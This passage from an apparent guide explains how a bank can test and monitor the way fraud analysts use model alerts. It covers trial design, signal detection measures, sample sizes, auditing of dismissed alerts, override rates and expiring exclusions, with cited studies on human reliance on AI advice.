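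In the United States, a misleading accuracy claim can break ordinary consumer-protection law. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 percent. Workado settled, and the FTC's order, made final in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has reliable evidence at the time.

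The complaint was as much about the failure to state a population as about the wrong number. High accuracy on academic writing is weak evidence of accuracy on blog posts, just as a supplier's result on a test set that is half fraudulent is weak evidence of how accurate the bank's alerts will be. Giving the source, period and population, as the two statements above do, would have let a buyer see that difference. These details also give the bank a record of the evidence behind its figure, which it would need if a regulator or one of its own analysts asked where the number came from.

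## Testing and monitoring what users do with the alerts

None of the experiments described so far tested an honest precision statement on people who handle rare-event alerts for a living, so the bank has to test whether its own wording helps. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the bank now has a better model. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, this model flags 86 frauds and 14 genuine payments. Its precision is 86 percent, but its overall accuracy is 99.7 percent, mostly because it correctly leaves 9,886 genuine payments alone. For each alert, an analyst reads the payment record and either stops the payment, which counts as accepting the alert, or lets it through.

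### A trial of the wording

The bank can randomly assign analysts to three groups, each of which reads something different before starting work:

- no figure
- "The model is 99.7 percent accurate."
- "Of every 100 alerts, about 86 are frauds and 14 are false alarms."

Everyone then works through the same past alerts, for which the bank already knows the right answers. In each group, a third of the analysts see an obvious false positive among their first ten alerts, and a third see it about two thirds of the way through. The rest never see one and should get an ordinary false alarm in its place, so that precision is the same for everyone. Enough alerts should follow the late error to show what analysts do next. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, the late error came at the last image, so only a trust rating could measure its effect.

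In the trial, 14 of every 100 alerts should be false, as in real work. Making half of them false would produce data on false alarms much faster, but analysts would soon notice that the stated accuracy was wrong, and the trial would then measure their reaction to a misleading figure.

The bank should randomise people rather than alerts, because an analyst who has read a statement of the model's accuracy will remember it when handling later alerts. If colleagues are likely to compare notes, it should randomise whole teams. A trial of two thresholds is easier, since each analyst can work at both in alternate weeks, in random order. Lasting differences between analysts then don't affect the comparison.

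Who takes part also matters. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. The bank's own analysts know what fraud looks like and have habits that strangers recruited online lack.

### Why a single acceptance rate misleads

An analyst who stops every flagged payment is right about 86 of 100 alerts, which looks like a good score even though she has not judged any of them herself.

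The share of alerts that people accept doesn't show how well they tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose 86 of 100 alerts are true, and two analysts each accept 86 alerts. One accepts 80 true alerts and 6 false ones, so she judges 88 of the 100 correctly. The other picks 86 at random, which gives her about 74 true alerts and 12 false ones, so she judges only about 76 correctly.

The trial should record the share of true alerts and the share of false alerts that each person accepts. Raees and Papangelis object that two common measures, how often people agree with an AI and how often they switch to its answer, do not account for whether the AI was right.

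These two shares still don't measure whether the alert changed anyone's mind, because an analyst might have stopped the payment anyway. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, people made a first decision before they saw the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted incorrect advice. But the bank's analysts never judge a payment before the alert arrives, and committing to an answer first may change how they respond. The bank could instead have them judge the same payments without alerts in a separate session some days earlier.

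### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, turns the two shares into two more useful quantities. *Discrimination* (d′) is the ability to tell true alerts from false ones. *Response bias* (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject alerts, whether or not they are right. With H as the share of true alerts accepted and F as the share of false alerts accepted,

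d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts false alerts as readily as true ones. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting alerts.

Suppose the group with no figure accepts 90 percent of true alerts and 40 percent of false ones, and a statement lowers the second share to 30 percent. There are two quite different ways this could happen:

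| | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Statement improves judgement | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Statement only makes people more cautious | 84.4% | 30% | 1.53 | −0.24 |

In the last row, analysts reject more alerts, both true and false, but are no better at spotting the false ones. For every 100 alerts, they wrongly stop 1.4 fewer genuine payments but let through 4.8 more frauds, which is almost certainly a bad exchange. The bank's original model raised 1,386 false alerts for its 86 true ones. With that model, the same shift would still let through 4.8 more frauds, but analysts would wrongly stop 139 fewer genuine payments, which might be worthwhile. A trial with an unrealistic share of false alerts could therefore lead a bank to choose the wrong statement.

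In a small sample, someone may accept all the alerts of one kind, which makes z infinite. A common fix adds half a case to each count. But if an analyst accepts all 86 true alerts and all 14 false ones, this fix gives her a d′ of about 0.7, although she did not distinguish the true alerts from the false ones. Adding 0.86 to each count for true alerts and 0.14 to each count for false ones gives the correct value of 0.

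Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond AI advice* on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its advice in 34 percent of cases where it was right and 20 percent where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were weak at distinguishing good advice from bad and mostly kept to their own view.

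Berger and colleagues suggest dropping the advice. Instead, a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. But a person must judge every case, which is the work an alert system is supposed to save. The bank could use this method for a small number of high-value payments.

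### What trust questionnaires miss

Measuring whether analysts follow a model's recommendations takes more work than asking how much they trust it. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), an early study of the problem, measured behaviour. Its 175 adult participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed more people. They sometimes saw a recommendation from a real model, and the researchers recorded whether they followed it.

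People followed 90.5 percent of the correct recommendations and 71.3 percent of the incorrect ones. They got only about 60 percent of the answers right, compared with 65 percent when they worked alone. Someone who looked only at their overall agreement rate of 81 percent might have thought their trust was healthy. They followed 72 percent of the incorrect recommendations about animals and 59 percent of those about crowds even when something was visibly wrong, such as a dark photograph or a very low probability from the model.

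The score was lower partly because the researchers made half of the recommendations wrong, although the models were right in 72 to 93 percent of cases. If 80 percent of the recommendations had been right and people had followed them at the same rates, they would have got 78 percent of the answers right, which would have looked like a success.

Participants could watch short videos about the model's training data, design, performance and individual predictions. Watching was optional for some questions and required for others. When participants watched the videos, they tended to agree more with both correct and incorrect recommendations. Someone who measured only agreement, or only trust, might have concluded that the videos worked.

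Suresh and colleagues didn't use a questionnaire, so they couldn't compare the two methods. A later experiment at Paderborn University compared them. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) repeatedly asked 131 people how much they trusted a simulated AI that helped them classify images. People who reported more trust accepted more advice, but the correlation was only 0.37, so trust explained about 14 percent of the variation in acceptance. They also gained more from correct advice (0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (−0.39). The trust ratings therefore partly reflected how readily people accepted advice, but gave little indication of how well they judged it.

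A single question is a crude measure, and better ones exist. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a validated three-item scale that responds to how trustworthy a system is and predicts whether people intend to rely on it. The review still concludes that a high or low score alone can't establish good judgement. People also don't always rely most on the source they trust most. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they found it socially easier to ask. The bank could give a questionnaire after the trial to help explain the result, but shouldn't use the scores to decide whether the trial succeeded.

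### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in the acceptance of false alerts from 40 to 30 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

But decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some analysts accept nearly everything and others tend to be suspicious. With 20 false alerts per person and an intraclass correlation (ρ in the earlier design effect formula) of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. The bank then needs 353 × 4.8 = 1,694 decisions per group, which takes about 85 people, or 255 across three groups.

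At a precision of 86 percent, each person has to work through about 143 alerts to see 20 false ones. Giving each person more alerts does little to reduce the number of people needed. Even with unlimited alerts per person, the bank would need about 71 people per group, because it learns little new from each extra decision by the same person. Halving the work to ten false alerts per person raises the number of people needed only to 99 per group. Longer sessions make sense if people are hard to recruit but easy to keep. Otherwise, it is better to use more people and shorter sessions.

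These numbers are a minimum, for three reasons. First, the intraclass correlation is a guess until the bank has run a pilot, and a value of 0.4 would raise the requirement from 85 to 152 people per group. Second, comparing all three groups with one another makes a chance difference more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 114. Third, the calculation covers only false alerts, and detecting a fall in the acceptance of true alerts from 90 to 85 percent takes about 141 people per group if the intraclass correlation is the same. A trial with 85 per group could therefore easily show that a statement reduces mistakes on false alerts but miss the larger harm it does by making people less likely to act on real fraud.

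Testing the timing of the obvious false positive requires even more people. With 85 per group, only about 28 would see it early, 28 late and 28 not at all. That is enough to compare the timings with all three statements pooled, if the effect is large. Testing whether one statement protects users better than another against an early error would take roughly four times as many people as a simple comparison with an effect of the same size.

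Few banks have several hundred fraud analysts. A smaller bank could run the trial jointly with others that use the same model, or run its own as a pilot and report the results with confidence intervals. A pilot with 20 analysts per group could rule out a large harmful effect, but it couldn't show which of two reasonable sentences works better.

### Auditing the alerts that users dismiss

After the trial, the bank still needs to monitor live use. Accepted alerts are the easiest to check, because they lead to investigations that show whether the alert was right. But if the bank checks only those, it will overestimate how well both the model and the analysts perform.

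If 430 of 500 fraud alerts are true, and analysts accept 90 percent of the true alerts and 40 percent of the false ones, they accept 415 alerts, of which 387 (93 percent) are true. They dismiss the other 85, of which 43 are frauds. About half of the dismissals are mistakes, even though the analysts recognise most false alarms, and reviewing only the accepted alerts would not reveal this.

The bank should therefore draw random samples from both groups and have reviewers label them without knowing what the analyst decided. It can sample the dismissed alerts more heavily, as it does with likely misses.

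### Reading override rates

Hospitals have long tracked how often staff override alerts, which means closing them without doing what they recommend. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that the rate can exceed 90 percent for medication alerts and warns that overriding can become a habit and lead clinicians to overlook true alerts. But a high rate doesn't prove that clinicians have formed this habit or missed true alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a nurse may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because it comes at the wrong moment or because she has a sound clinical reason.

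With the bank's original model, for example, an analyst who checked every alert and made no mistakes would still dismiss 94 percent of them. The warning sign would be an analyst dismissing alerts without checking them, so the bank should log whether she opened the payment record and how long she spent on it.

An average override rate for a whole organisation can also hide large differences between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts that warned doctors about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall, but the rate was 4 percent in emergency care, 52 percent in family and internal medicine and 57 percent in rheumatology.

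In the same data, doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and only about 4 percent of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could go on taking it. The override rate can't show whether that reasoning was medically sound, but it suggests that as a specific question to investigate. Family doctors and rheumatologists may also see more such patients, so the family doctors' overrides aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

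Sometimes the alert's design is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It fires if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished, so the doctor can't do anything useful with it. Better training or a more persuasive accuracy statement wouldn't help.

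Asking users why they dismissed each alert makes the dismissal rate easier to interpret, as long as the list of reasons is short. The bank could offer "genuine payment", "duplicate", "already dealt with" and "no time to check". "No time to check" matters most because it points to a staffing problem or a threshold that is too low.

Developers are also tempted to use override data to remove whichever alerts people usually ignore. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning model that predicted overrides with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, and warns that some of the alerts it would remove might be important. Such a model learns which alerts people override, but people may be wrong to override some of them. If doctors overrode 90 percent of alerts, a program that always predicted an override would be 90 percent accurate,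 but acting on its predictions would switch off every alert.

### A rule for revising the stated figure

A stated figure that was right in June may be wrong by December. The bank should decide in advance what will make it change the figure. Otherwise, it may publish improvements promptly and explain away declines.

The bank can use the range in its accuracy statement to decide when to replace the accuracy figure. After finding that 430 of 500 alerts were right, it expects 79 to 93 of the next 100 to be right. Each month, it labels 100 randomly chosen alerts as right or wrong. If the number right falls outside that range, the bank tells analysts that the figure is under review and labels another 100. If fewer than 161 or more than 183 of the combined 200 are right, it replaces the figure.

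The second sample is needed because monitoring can produce false alarms too. Even if nothing changes, about one month in twenty will fall outside the range by chance, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is close to a half. The rule is also slow to detect small declines. A monthly sample would have about a 72 percent chance of showing a fall in precision to 76 percent, but only a 26 percent chance of showing a fall to 81 percent. The bank should therefore also combine the samples from the last six months and compare the result with the original figure.

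After some changes, such as a new model version or threshold, the bank should measure precision again without waiting for the monthly sample. If precision falls below the level at which an alert is worth acting on, the bank has to change what it tells users to do with alerts as well as the precision it states.

### Whether users notice when quality falls

The bank might hope its analysts would notice a decline in accuracy before the monthly sample showed it. The Paderborn experiment tested something similar. Participants first classified 216 images alone, either abstract shapes or pictures that might be real or computer-generated. In a later session they did so again with advice from the simulated AI. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 images. Accuracy then dropped to 75, 60 and 45 percent in successive blocks of 24, and returned to 90 percent for the last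 72. Nobody told participants about the change or whether their answers were right.

They accepted 85.5 percent of the correct advice and 45.2 percent of the incorrect advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they did no better than if they had accepted all the advice. The published counts imply that they were right about 66 percent of the time alone and 79 percent with advice, compared with 80 percent for someone who always accepted it.

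Participants noticed the decline late. The first drop, to 75 percent, made no clear difference to their reported trust. Trust fell and distrust rose only after the blocks at 60 and 45 percent, according to the article's results and conclusion (its abstract states the reverse). Neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved, but people's performance did, and their use of the advice looked much as it had before the decline. A manager watching only the trust ratings would have seen a lasting problem that wasn't visible in people's behaviour.

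Peters and Scharlau also told half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This instruction did not reliably change how often participants accepted either incorrect or correct advice. Those who received it accepted 44.2 percent of the incorrect advice, compared with 46.0 percent in the other group, and 85.1 percent of the correct advice, compared with 85.9 percent.

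A sudden drop in quality can do more damage. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI's quality fell sharply after 20 of 30 rounds. The share of good decisions dropped from 70 to 21 percent over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33 percent in the last five. Four of the 48 participants whose earlier performance was good enough to serve as a baseline got back to 90 percent of it. Their own first answers were hardly affected, so the decline came from how they used the advice.

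Fraud analysts see the evidence behind each alert and often learn the outcome, so they should be better at noticing a drop in accuracy than people who get no feedback. But a slow decline is hard for anyone to notice while doing the work. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) makes the same point about medical AI, whose performance may decline gradually without anyone noticing unless it is monitored continuously. The bank can measure how well its analysts judge accuracy by asking them each month how many of their last 100 alerts were right and comparing their answers with the labelled sample. It can also occasionally test them on past alerts with extra false ones mixed in, but it should not lower the quality of live alerts as a test.

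### Exclusions that outlive their purpose

Monitoring also has to cover situations where the system no longer raises alerts. When a false alarm keeps recurring, an analyst may ask for an exclusion, a rule that stops alerts in that situation, like the one suggested earlier for regular rent payments.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such decisions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, they found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. One exclusion had a note for users to replace it with something narrower, but it had not changed in three and a half years.

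Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alert they find useless. An exclusion stops those alerts, so it also removes the reason to review the rule again. The timing of removals is consistent with this, since about three quarters came within a year and hardly any after two. But they didn't measure why maintainers left exclusions in place, and many maintainers may have been right to do so. Exclusions lasted about as long when a rule was the only one covering a type of attack as when other rules covered it too. That comparison included only 71 exclusions of the first kind, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

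The exact counts are also uncertain. The researchers used a program to detect exclusions, and one of them checked a sample of the changes it identified by hand. Of those he could judge, 83 percent were real. The collection also serves many organisations, so a single bank that tunes rules for its own customers might clean them up more or less often.

If the bank added two exclusions a month and they lasted as long as those in SigmaHQ, about 64 of the 72 would still be in force after three years. Each might be sensible on its own, but together they could hide a lot of fraud. Precision would look better because the muted false alarms would no longer count against it.

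Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that keeping it requires a decision. The bank should also name an owner for each exclusion and record the reason for it. The system can keep scoring excluded payments and store the alerts it would have raised. Before renewing an exclusion, the owner labels a random sample of those alerts to check whether any were frauds.
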